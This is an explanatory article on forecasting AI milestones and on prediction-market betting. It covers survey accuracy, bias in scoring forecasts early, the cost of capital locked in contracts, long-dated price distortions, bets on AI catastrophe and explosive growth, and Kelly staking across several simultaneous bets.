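The 421 respondents were far from typical of the public, or even of AI researchers. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. Nearly three quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

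| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
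| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models in four areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. It removed the fourth category, persuasion, so that question had no result. The three medians have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored, although three questions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

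The largest error was on revenue. The starting figure in the survey was partly out of date, but Epoch AI doubts this explains the whole error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the corrected figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. Some respondents gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained the true value 58% of the time for revenue, and between 70% and 87% of the time for the five benchmarks.

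The survey also shows the advantage of answering late. While it was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from about 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the final result. The median afterwards was about 10% above it, which was an overreaction but a smaller error.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, answered about a week before the o3 announcement and came third overall. In a review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath. She predicted about $17 billion in revenue. Her record is the reverse of the common view that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

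A public scenario is harder to grade. *AI 2027* described in detail how AI might develop from 2025 to 2027, and its authors had to invent a scoring method afterwards. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Weighting each prediction equally, rather than grouping predictions by category, would have given a mean of 75%, which Lifland and Kokotajlo considered a worse indicator. In July 2026, after more data came in, they raised their estimate to about 75%.

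### Cotra's predictions for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra published new forecasts, including one for the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system can complete in about half of its attempts. The record was then just under five hours. Her median forecast for the record at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours.

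In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 test tasks that would take people more than eight hours. By early March, Planned Obsolescence (2026) gave a revised guess of over 100 hours, up from 24. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, doubted that her colleagues could build tasks long enough to check it. On a site that averages scores over time, she would have gained by updating her forecast that day, while in a one-shot contest she could not have changed it.

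She did not change every number. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI systems would fully automate AI research and development by the end of the year. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high. The new evidence made 10% seem about right to her again, so she left it alone.

Cotra also made ten predictions in pairs, each with an easier task that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave it about a 20% chance of managing. She scored them on 13 August with help from two AI models (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

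| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status in August | Harder task (20%) | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a fairly coherent four-minute video | Not yet, but on track | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet, but possible this year |
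| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the weakest on sale | Probably done | Make a game as good as a named favourite | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

Whether several of these predictions count as correct depends heavily on the judge. The two models gave different answers about the birthday party, and one answered that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it. AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but people told Cotra that the systems couldn't explain their results well enough to write the mathematics paper unaided. She still felt that prediction had been "beaten in spirit".

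Mathematics was well ahead of her expectations, the two games categories were a bit ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on track. Overall, she estimated that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

She did not think she should mechanically raise her probabilities for more extreme milestones, such as fully automating AI research, because of this. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make tasks easier for AI. People whose views she respected had also told her in January that her forecasts for the extreme milestones were probably somewhat too high. In the running example, A's success raises the probability of C from 30% to 41% only because the forecaster assumes a strong link through B. If A were easier for reasons that didn't apply to B or C, the increase should be smaller. The 2025 survey gives this caution some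 support. Respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 forecast the AI research benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later, so a year of benchmark results did little to show whose long-term view was better.

### The bias in scoring early

Cotra's August review came more than four months before her deadline. A milestone can be confirmed as soon as it occurs, but nobody can confirm that it failed to occur "by 31 December" until that date. Reviews before the deadline can therefore confirm only the milestones that have already occurred.

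If 100 separate milestones like A each have a 60% chance of occurring during the year, about 37 will have occurred by midsummer, and none will have officially failed. Someone who scored only the settled questions would find that every 60% forecast had come true, and would conclude that the forecaster was much too cautious. The correct comparison is between the number that have occurred and the number the forecaster should have expected by midsummer, which is also about 37.

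Cotra expected about five of her ten tasks to be done by the end of the year. If each task had the same chance of being completed on any given day, she should have expected about 3.7 by 13 August. She counted two as done, one as probably done and one as done in spirit, so by this rough measure progress was close to her prediction. If the chance rises through the year as systems improve, she should have expected fewer than 3.7 by August, and four would put AI ahead of her forecast. Her estimate of 30–50% is an overall impression that the count alone can't confirm.

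The same problem affects tests of AI systems as forecasters. Researchers often give a model questions about the past to avoid waiting for the answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) compare this to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no couldn't be confirmed until 2040. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers like this. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the time of scoring. Of Cotra's ten predictions, only the one about the Mathematical Olympiad, which took place in July, would meet that condition in August.

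Forecasting sites can create a related incentive to exaggerate. Suppose a site averages scores only over the time a question stays open, and checks at midsummer and at the end of the year whether A has occurred. If A occurs in the first half, the question closes and the first-half forecast determines the whole score. Otherwise that forecast counts for only half. Early forecasts therefore carry more weight when the answer is yes, so a forecaster who believes 60% gets the best expected Brier score by entering 71% in the first half. Metaculus prevents this by averaging up to the scheduled closing date even if a question resolves early, with scores of 0 for the remaining days. GJ Open usually closes such questions as soon as the event happens, and Sempere and Lawsen proved in 2021 that its scoring rule could reward people for entering much higher probabilities than they believed.

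Reviews of forecasts for the end of 2026 need the same care until the year is over. In late October, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared results so far with forecasts by experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and himself. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the companies had passed that by July. Todd had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32%, and the best system reached 94% by September. That forecast is already wrong, because the record score can't fall. But his revenue forecast of $225 billion, the one he thinks may prove too high, can't be judged a miss until the year ends.

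## Money tied up until a milestone resolves

Someone who buys a contract on an exchange pays the full price upfront and, unless they sell it, gets nothing back until the milestone resolves. If the forecaster in the running example buys C today, they give up whatever that money would have earned over the next three years. The $0.08 edge on C doesn't account for this cost.

### The hurdle for a fully paid contract

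Suppose a contract costs *q* and resolves in *T* years, and the forecaster gives the milestone a probability of *p*. If the money could earn a yearly return of *r* elsewhere, *q* dollars would grow to *q*(1 + *r*)ᵀ over the same period. The contract's expected payout is *p* dollars, so buying it beats the alternative, on average, only if

*p* / *q* > (1 + *r*)ᵀ.

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives the example of a trader who thinks a $0.50 contract has a 60% chance of paying $1. The expected gain is 20%, which is excellent if the contract resolves tomorrow. If it resolves in five years, the gain is only 3.7% a year, and a bond yielding 4% would earn more with much less risk.

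In the running example, all three contracts beat a 4% alternative.

| Milestone | Years to resolution | Expected total return | Expected yearly return | Highest price worth paying if *r* is 4% | Highest price worth paying if *r* is 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20% | 20% | $0.577 | $0.536 |
| B | 2 | 29% | 13.4% | $0.416 | $0.359 |
| C | 3 | 36% | 10.9% | $0.267 | $0.214 |

C has the highest total return but the lowest yearly return. If the forecaster could earn 12% a year elsewhere, C would no longer be worth its price of $0.22.

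The choice between the two rankings depends on what the forecaster can do with the money once A resolves. A dollar spent on A becomes $1.20, on average, after one year. If it then earns 4% a year, it grows to about $1.30 by the end of year 3, which is less than the $1.36 expected from C. If the forecaster can find another bet as good as A every year, it grows to $1.73. The two contracts are equally good if the money can earn about 6.6% a year after A resolves. A forecaster who regularly finds good short bets should therefore prefer A, while one whose only alternative is a savings account should prefer C. (Sharing one bankroll among several bets raises further questions, which the next section takes up.)

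*r* should be the return the forecaster would otherwise earn on the money. Maresca uses 4% a year for safe assets and an expected 10% for shares, with typical movements of 16% a year around that average. Someone who would otherwise leave the money in a current account can use a much lower figure.

Lock-up also makes waiting slightly more valuable. If waiting for A's result has the same expected profit as buying B now, a forecaster who waits can also earn interest on $0.35 for a year, which at 4% comes to $0.014 per contract. That interest makes waiting the better choice when the two options are otherwise equal, but an expected price rise of two cents would outweigh it.

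Selling early shortens the wait but doesn't remove its cost. The next buyer of a contract on C also has to wait until the end of year 3, so they will pay less for it.

### Why long-dated prices move toward 50%

Other traders face the same hurdle, so it also affects the market price. Antweiler (2012) identified two effects in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*. Fewer people trade, because some expected profits are too small to justify the wait. The price also shifts, because the two sides of a bet must put up different amounts of money.

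If a yes contract costs $0.20 and a no contract costs $0.80, a trader who thinks yes is underpriced by two cents expects a 10% return, while one who thinks no is underpriced by two cents expects only 2.5%. If the contracts resolve in a year and both traders could earn 4% elsewhere, the first buys and the second stays out. More of the traders who would have pushed the price of yes down therefore stay out, and the price ends up too high. When yes costs more than $0.50, the same process makes its price too low.

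Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out which traders drop out. Let *b* = (1 + *r*)ᵀ. A trader with belief *p* who cares only about average profit buys yes at price *q* if *p* is above *bq*, buys no if 1 − *p* is above *b*(1 − *q*), and otherwise does nothing. At a price of $0.80 with *b* = 1.1, yes buyers need a belief above 88% and no buyers need one below 78%. The range where nobody trades extends eight points above the price but only two below it, so the market usually loses more buyers of yes. Page and Clemen prove that a small increase in *b* moves the price toward 50% for many ordinary distributions of belief, including any symmetric distribution with a single peak.

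If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, then at C's three-year price of $0.22 they need a belief above 24.7% to buy yes, or below 12.3% to buy no. If most well-informed traders gave C a 13% chance, none of them would have a reason to correct the price. This matters to a forecaster who considers the market's view before settling on 30%, because traders could believe the chance is well below 22%.

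To test the theory, Page and Clemen collected 512,612 transactions in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a former betting exchange. The markets covered sport, politics and other events, and lasted 205 days on average. Contracts priced at $0.20 paid out only 15.3% of the time, and those priced at $0.80 paid out 87.4%. The distortion was stronger more than 100 days before expiry, as the model predicts. It was also much stronger in politics, where the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. Page and Clemen know of no established reason for that.

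Other factors besides lock-up probably distort prices too. In the model, no rational trader would pay more than 1/*b* for a contract, and the distortion should be greatest near $0 and $1. On Intrade, people did trade at those extremes, and the prices there were fairly accurate. Page and Clemen suggest that some of those traders may have enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence what other people inferred from the price. In research on Kalshi, Burgi, Deng and Whelan reproduced the same kind of distortion by assuming modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overstate small probabilities. Events further away are also harder to predict, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of waiting on prices from the effect of ordinary ignorance.

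### A market of simulated traders

Maresca used simulated markets to try to separate the two. Each market had ten traders, all run by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. Each trader started with $10,000 and privately saw the result of 200 random draws at the event's true probability. That probability was 5% in half the markets and 95% in the rest. Instructions in plain English gave half the traders in each market a high tolerance for risk and the other half a medium tolerance.

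The traders had ten rounds to buy and sell contracts. They could then put their remaining cash into a safe asset or a riskier one resembling the stock market. Maresca varied whether the event would resolve in four days or two years, and whether open positions earned interest at the safe rate. Each of the four combinations had 100 markets. The clues were equally good in all of them, so a longer wait didn't make the event harder to predict.

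| Result at the end of trading | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 4 days, interest | 2 years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pricing error (percentage points) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Share of wealth in contracts | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| Gap between buying and selling prices (cents) | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

Without interest, the longer horizon increased the average pricing error by 0.72 percentage points. Maresca's version of Antweiler's model, extended to fit the experiment, had predicted an increase of about six points. Interest cut the increase by about 83%, to 0.12 points.

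The result for prices is less secure than the result for participation. Maresca measured prices by the last trade in each market, but when he used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell instead, the horizon effect at the end of trading fell to 0.40 points and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.112). The change in the share of wealth in contracts, by contrast, was far too large for chance to explain. Interest may therefore matter to a bettor mainly because it brings in more people to trade with.

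Simulated traders may also behave differently from people. Maresca cites research in which markets of language models stayed close to textbook prices and produced smaller bubbles than human markets. He argues that this matters less here, because a rational trader should respond to a better return elsewhere. But he left out traders with a low tolerance for risk, who had rarely bought contracts in his trial runs, and each simulation offered only one market. A person choosing among dozens of bets has more uses for their cash, and the best may be another bet that resolves next month.

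### What traders charge for waiting

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, measured the cost of waiting from real trades on Polymarket. They looked for contracts whose outcome was almost certain, because doubt about the outcome can explain little of those contracts' discount from the $1 payout. In 2025, Polymarket had a question on whether Jesus Christ would return that year, and for months a "no" contract cost about $0.96. A buyer who held it to the end would earn roughly 4.2%, about as much as a safe investment paid, so the price didn't mean that traders saw a 4% chance of the Second Coming.

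Gebele and Matthes used markets that lasted at least two weeks and where one side had stayed at $0.90 or more for seven days in a row. They left out those that later reversed sharply. For each length of time to settlement, they took the highest prices, which should reflect the least doubt about the outcome, and converted the discount from $1 into a yearly rate. The rate averaged 3.06% when they used only the very highest prices, and 4.36% or 6.89% when they used slightly lower ones.

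They then checked how much of the apparent mispricing these rates could explain. Among contracts costing $0.90 or more, the gap between price and outcome widened by about 1.7 percentage points for each additional 100 days to settlement. Adjusting prices for the three rates reduced this widening by 48%, 60% and 88%, and after the largest adjustment the remainder was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The reductions were slightly larger when they estimated the rates from one group of events and applied them to another.

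These rates may overstate the effect of waiting alone. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that even the highest prices reflect some doubt about the outcome, and that the rates also include the risk of a problem with the exchange or its judge. Leaving out markets that reversed is also a problem, because a buyer at the time couldn't have known which ones to avoid. Still, 3% to 7% is a reasonable range to try for *r* when reading a long-dated Polymarket price.

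Some markets let traders recover part of their money early. Suppose Polymarket asks which of three companies will have the best AI model on a certain date, and exactly one answer can win. Someone who holds a no contract on each of the first two companies will receive at least $1, and another $1 if the third company wins. Polymarket lets them convert the two contracts into $1 of collateral now and a yes contract on the third company. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts in these linked markets traded closer to $1, especially when there were many possible answers. A yes/no question such as "Will C happen by the end of year 3?" doesn't offer this conversion.

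### Interest on open positions

Both large exchanges now pay interest on at least some open positions. Kalshi began paying 4.05% a year on both cash and open positions in October 2024. Maresca gave the rate as 3.25% in February 2026, and Kalshi's help page listed 3.50% in March, with a warning that it could change at any time, so a bettor should check the current rate before making a long-term bet.

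Since September 2025, Polymarket has paid a 4% yield on selected markets only. According to Digital Money Box's *Polymarket Lures Bettors With Highest 4% Yield Amid Kalshi’s Weekly Volume Surge*, these included the 2028 US presidential race, the 2026 midterm elections and the leadership of several countries. A contract on an AI milestone may not qualify, and the exchange can change or cap the rate.

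Interest on Kalshi would cover most of the cost of waiting for C if the alternative is a safe 4%. At that rate, the $0.22 for one contract would earn about 2.7 cents over three years. Kalshi's 3.5% interest would return about 2.3 cents if the contract's price averaged $0.22 over that time. Interest would cover a much smaller part of the cost for someone who would otherwise buy stocks.

However, the exchanges pay interest on a position's current value, not on what the buyer paid. If B failed and the price of C fell to $0.05, the yearly interest would drop from about 0.8 cents per contract to less than 0.2. A bond would keep paying interest on the full amount.

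Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts stayed closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, as one would expect if interest reduces the cost of waiting. The exchanges also differ in their users, fees and rules, so this comparison can't show that interest was the cause. Gebele and Matthes also describe how Polymarket's payments on only some markets could backfire. Yes and no contracts together always pay $1, so a trader can hold both in a qualifying market and collect the 4% with little risk. Traders might then demand a higher return on markets that don't qualify, though Gebele and Matthes hadn't yet seen clear signs of this.

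### When a dollar's usefulness depends on the outcome

The hurdle formula treats a dollar as equally useful whether or not the milestone occurs. That is reasonable for a benchmark score, but less so for a milestone such as AI doing most paid work, which could change what money can buy and how much of it the forecaster needs.

Let *v* be the usefulness of a dollar if the milestone occurs, relative to a dollar if it doesn't. Someone stakes $1 on the milestone at 4:1, so they win $4 if it occurs and lose $1 otherwise. The expected benefit is 4*pv* − (1 − *p*), which is positive only if

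*p* > 1 / (1 + 4*v*).

If *v* is 1, the bettor needs a probability above 20%. If a dollar would be worth half as much after the milestone, they need more than one third. If it would be worth a tenth as much, they need more than 71%.

The person on the other side benefits from the same change, because they would pay out the $4 in dollars that had become less useful. If both people think *v* is one half, someone who gives the milestone a 30% chance should bet against it at 4:1, even though those odds correspond to only 20%. The quoted odds are therefore a poor guide to what either person believes.

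The forecaster's contracts A, B and C all stop being worth buying if *v* falls below about two thirds, even before counting the cost of waiting. If C's milestone made the forecaster much richer through their other investments, the contract's edge could easily disappear.

A dollar can also become more useful. A translator who expects to lose their income when AI reaches some level of ability would need money most then. If *v* is 2, a 4:1 bet on arrival is worthwhile at any probability above 11%, because it is partly insurance.

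### Paying the winner in advance

If the milestone is the end of humanity, *v* is zero and no odds are high enough. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, made a bet that avoided this problem. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control had not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

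Yudkowsky thus received his winnings while he could still spend them. He has to repay only if he is wrong, in which case he has in effect borrowed the money at about 5.5% a year above inflation, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years.

Caplan bears the whole cost of waiting. If he could have earned 2% above inflation elsewhere, his $100 would have grown to about $129 in 2017 dollars. He needed at least a 65% chance of getting the $200 to do better than that. To be repaid, he needs humanity to survive and Yudkowsky to be alive, solvent and willing to pay. Suppose Caplan saw a 5% chance that AI would end the world and a 10% chance that Yudkowsky would fail to pay if it didn't. His expected repayment would be $171, a return of about 4.2% a year above inflation. This is well above 2%, but below the 5% or more that someone might hope to earn from shares.

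An estimated default risk of 10% may be too high for two public figures who know each other's reputations, but it could be far too low for strangers in different countries, since a lender would have little hope of enforcing the debt.

A bigger problem is that the borrower may have cheaper ways to get the money. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 from a bank at 3% above inflation, he would have owed about $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and he wouldn't have had to repay either debt if humanity had died out. The bank loan would be cheaper however likely he thought the catastrophe was. He could also have spent his own savings and given up only the interest. Advance payment is therefore financially attractive only to someone who expects catastrophe and can't borrow more cheaply. Both men may have cared more about putting their disagreement on record than about $100.

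### The August 2026 bet on explosive growth

People would still be alive to collect after rapid economic growth, so bets on it can use more ordinary terms. In an August 2026 post on X, the economist Benjamin Moll proposed a bet on whether AI would cause explosive growth. The philosopher William MacAskill suggested terms, and three other people joined the bet. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out three separate bets at 4:1.

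| Expects fast growth | Stake | Bets against it | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | Total | $240,000 |

The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US output per person is at least 15% above its previous peak, meaning the highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. If output per person fell by 10% and then rose by 20%, it would be only 8% above the old peak, so that rebound wouldn't count. The bettors also agreed to count only humans in the population, even if official statistics some day include AI systems.

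These rules make disputes less likely, but they set a strict cutoff. Growth of 14% every year until 2033 would transform the country, but the fast-growth side would still lose. If the official data series ends or the result is ambiguous, a neutral arbiter will decide, but the bettors haven't yet chosen one.

The bet between Moll and MacAskill has no escrow, so each side can keep its stake invested until someone has to pay. This removes the largest cost of a long bet. If both had put their stakes into an account that earned no interest until early 2034, about seven and a half years later, they would have lost whatever they could have earned elsewhere. At 4% a year, Moll would give up about $13,700 on his $40,000, which is more than the $10,000 he could win, so he would lose money even if he were certain to be right. MacAskill would give up only about $3,400, but he would need about a 27% chance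 of winning to break even, instead of 20%.

If the stakes aren't tied up until the bet resolves, the loser may default. The agreement describes the bet as an honour commitment backed by reputation. If the fast-growth side saw a 10% chance that the losers wouldn't pay, the probability of fast growth it needed to break even would rise from 20% to about 22%. A boom might make Ho richer and better able to pay the $200,000 he would owe, unless it also destroyed his source of income.

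**Inflation indexing.** The agreement states all amounts in August 2026 dollars and adjusts them for consumer prices until settlement. Without this, inflation of 3% a year would reduce the real value of a payment in early 2034 by about a fifth. Indexing protects what the money can buy, but the winner may need it less by then. If explosive growth halved the usefulness of each dollar, the fast-growth side would still need a probability of one third to break even.

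If MacAskill won, Moll would pay $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or other threats to humanity's survival. How useful that would be to MacAskill depends on whether such work would still be short of money once explosive growth had begun, and whether the money would come too late to help.

The fast-growth side wins as soon as an official release shows a qualifying quarter. If the figure is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bet settles on the third official estimate for that quarter, and later revisions don't reopen it. A qualifying quarter in 2030 would bring payment that year instead of in 2034. If payment came three and a half years sooner and money could earn 2% a year above inflation, the required probability would fall only from 20% to about 19%.

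Moll and Ho, on the other side, couldn't collect until the first estimate for the last quarter of 2033 appeared, even if growth stayed at 2% and everyone came to regard the outcome as obvious. They have no money locked up in the meantime, but for more than seven years they must be able to pay $240,000.

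## How much to stake when several bets are open

A bettor who cared only about expected profit would put the whole $10,000 into C, which has the highest expected return of the three contracts, and would have a 70% chance of losing it all. A bettor who wants to keep betting needs a rule that weighs the possible gain against the damage a loss would do.

### The stake on one contract

John Kelly's 1956 rule is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a bettor who follows the rule never stakes the whole bankroll on a bet that could lose. The rule also suits money that the bettor reinvests, because gains and losses then multiply. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so maximising expected log wealth on each bet gives the fastest growth over a long series.

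Suppose the forecaster stakes a share *f* of the bankroll on yes contracts that cost *q*. Each dollar of bankroll becomes 1 − *f* + *f*/*q* if the milestone occurs and 1 − *f* if it doesn't. With a probability of *p*, the expected logarithm is

*G*(*f*) = *p* ln(1 − *f* + *f*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

At the best stake, a slightly larger bet would add nothing, so the slope of *G* is zero:

*p*(1 − *q*) / (*q* + *f*(1 − *q*)) = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *f*).

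Multiplying out leaves *p* − *q* = *f*(1 − *q*), so the Kelly stake is

*f* = (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

This is the edge divided by the profit on a winning contract. If *p* is below *q*, the forecaster buys "No" contracts, and the stake is (*q* − *p*)/*q*.

| Milestone | Edge | Kelly stake | Dollars | Contracts | Expected growth in log wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.10 | 20% | $2,000 | 4,000 | 0.0201 |
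| B | $0.10 | 15.4% | $1,538 | 4,396 | 0.0212 |
| C | $0.08 | 10.3% | $1,026 | 4,662 | 0.0173 |
| Total | | 45.6% | $4,564 | | |

A growth figure of 0.0201 means that wealth grows by about 2% per bet over a long series. *Kelly criterion and fractional Kelly strategy for non-mutually exclusive bets* (Jacot and Mochkovitch, 2023) gives the same stake and growth for a bet with the same terms as A, even odds and a 60% chance of winning.

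The formula assumes that the forecaster's probabilities are correct, that they can stake any amount at the quoted price, and that each bet settles before the next begins. Private bets often break the second assumption, because the other person may offer only a fixed sum. If somebody offered A only as a $5,000 bet, the forecaster should decline despite the edge, because staking half the bankroll would give a growth of −0.034. Any fixed stake above about $3,900 on A is worse than no bet.

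A, B and C break the third assumption, because all three would be open during the first year.

### Several bets at once

Suppose the forecaster finds two unrelated milestones, each with a 60% chance and a price of $0.50, that resolve on the same day. If one bet settled before the other began, the forecaster would stake 20% of the bankroll on the first and 20% of the new bankroll on the second. The second stake would be larger after a win and smaller after a loss. When both bets are open together, the forecaster can't make that adjustment, and has to choose one pair of stakes for all four possible results. With a share *f* on each, expected log wealth is

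0.36 ln(1 + 2*f*) + 0.48 ln(1) + 0.16 ln(1 − 2*f*),

which is highest at about 19.2% instead of 20%.

Grant, Johnstone and Kwon (2008), in *Optimal Betting Strategies for Simultaneous Games*, found a way to get the adjustment back. Bookmakers often sell multibets, which pay only if several results all occur. If the payouts multiply, a multibet on both of these milestones costs $0.25 per dollar of payout. The forecaster can then stake 16% of the bankroll on each milestone and 4% on the multibet. This leaves 144% of the bankroll if both occur, 96% if one does and 64% if neither does, exactly as if the forecaster had bet in sequence. Grant and colleagues prove that this works in general for Kelly bettors and for those who stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. They conclude that such bettors have reason to wait and bet in sequence only if they expect the odds to improve. The result depends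 on somebody selling the multibet at that price, which a forecaster can't count on for AI milestones.

Without multibets, the forecaster has to consider every combination of results. Each new bet doubles the number of combinations, from eight with three bets to 1,024 with ten. In *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws*, Tepelyan and Lam (2026) put the practical limit for this direct method at about 24 bets, or nearly 17 million combinations.

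They avoid the list by rewriting the logarithm of final wealth, *X*, as an integral:

ln *X* = ∫₀^∞ (e^(−*t*) − e^(−*tX*)) / *t* d*t*.

For independent bets, the average of e^(−*tX*) is a product with one simple factor for each bet, so a computer can evaluate a set of stakes on 200 bets with 200 factors at each value of *t*, instead of checking 2²⁰⁰ combinations of outcomes. On problems with ten bets, the method matched the answers from checking every combination. The shortcut fails if the bets are linked, and Tepelyan and Lam leave that case to future work.

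They also tested a simpler approach, which ranks the bets by the growth each would give alone and works out joint stakes for only the best few. It did almost exactly as well as a much slower search for the best subset of the same size. Someone with a long list of possible bets can use this approach in a spreadsheet.

If the milestones are independent, the forecaster can still decide which bets to include one milestone at a time. *Utility-Invariant Support Selection and Eventwise Decoupling for Simultaneous Independent Multi-Outcome Bets* (2026) proves that the other bets and the bettor's attitude to risk affect only the sizes of the stakes, not which outcomes are worth backing.

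Tepelyan and Lam find that with many independent bets, the best stakes add up to nearly the whole bankroll. With ten unrelated bets like A, the separate Kelly stakes would total 200%, which is impossible. The joint optimum is just under 10% on each, or 99.9% in all. The chance that all ten fail is about one in 10,000, so the rule leaves only about $11 in cash. A forecaster who followed it would have almost nothing left for a better bet the next month, and would be relying heavily on the ten milestones being unrelated.

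### Money that comes back at different times

A's stake is tied up for one year and C's for three. If the forecaster makes all three bets at their separate Kelly stakes, $5,436 stays in cash. If A occurs, cash rises to $9,436 at the end of the first year, and the forecaster can use the winnings for new bets. If A does not occur, cash stays at $5,436. The $1,026 in C can't fund another bet until the end of year 3 unless the forecaster sells the contracts.

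Dividing each bet's growth figure by its wait gives 0.020 a year for A, 0.011 for B and 0.006 for C, which ranks the bets in the same order as their yearly returns.

*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an AI agent for prediction markets whose ranking favours contracts that resolve sooner when their edges are similar. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) treats a similar choice for a bettor who sees a series of horse races. An accepted bet ties up the bettor's capital until it settles, so the bettor should accept only bets whose Kelly growth meets a set threshold.

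*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) shows that for repeated bets on one milestone, a Kelly bettor's bankroll should include contracts already held, valued at the current price, as well as cash. The Kelly stake is a fraction of that total and includes the existing contracts. Suppose the forecaster holds 4,000 contracts on A and $8,000 in cash, with no other bets, and the price drops to $0.40 while their probability stays at 60%. The total is now $9,600 and the Kelly stake is one third of it, or 8,000 contracts, so the forecaster should buy 4,000 more. If the price instead rose to $0.60, they would have no edge and should sell all their contracts.

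This valuation can mislead when the bets are on different milestones. Contracts on C are part of the forecaster's wealth, but the forecaster has to find a buyer for them before using that money to bet on anything else.

### The value of a reserve

Suppose that a month after making all three bets, the forecaster finds a contract on a fourth milestone, D. It costs $0.50, and they think D is 80% likely. If this were their only bet, they would stake (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50, or 60% of the bankroll, but only 54% is free.

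The forecaster should stake less than the remaining 54% on D, because staking all of it would leave them with nothing if all four milestones failed. If the four milestones were independent, the best stake on D would be about 44% of the original bankroll. The earlier bets therefore reduce the best stake on D by more than the shortage of cash alone would.

The *value of a reserve* is the expected growth that unstaked money will add through later bets, minus the expected growth the forecaster gives up by staking less now. Staking half the Kelly amount on A, B and C would leave 77% of the bankroll unstaked.

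| Stakes on A, B and C | Growth from A, B and C | Best stake on D | Growth added by D | Total if D is offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full separate Kelly stakes | 0.056 | 44% | 0.156 | 0.212 |
| Half of those stakes | 0.044 | 58% | 0.184 | 0.228 |
| None | 0 | 60% | 0.193 | 0.193 |

Halving the early stakes lowers growth by 0.012 if no offer like D appears and adds 0.028 to the growth from D if one does. The reserve is therefore worth keeping if the forecaster puts the chance of such an offer while the early bets are open above about 44%. Making no early bets is the worst plan in the table even if D is certain to appear.

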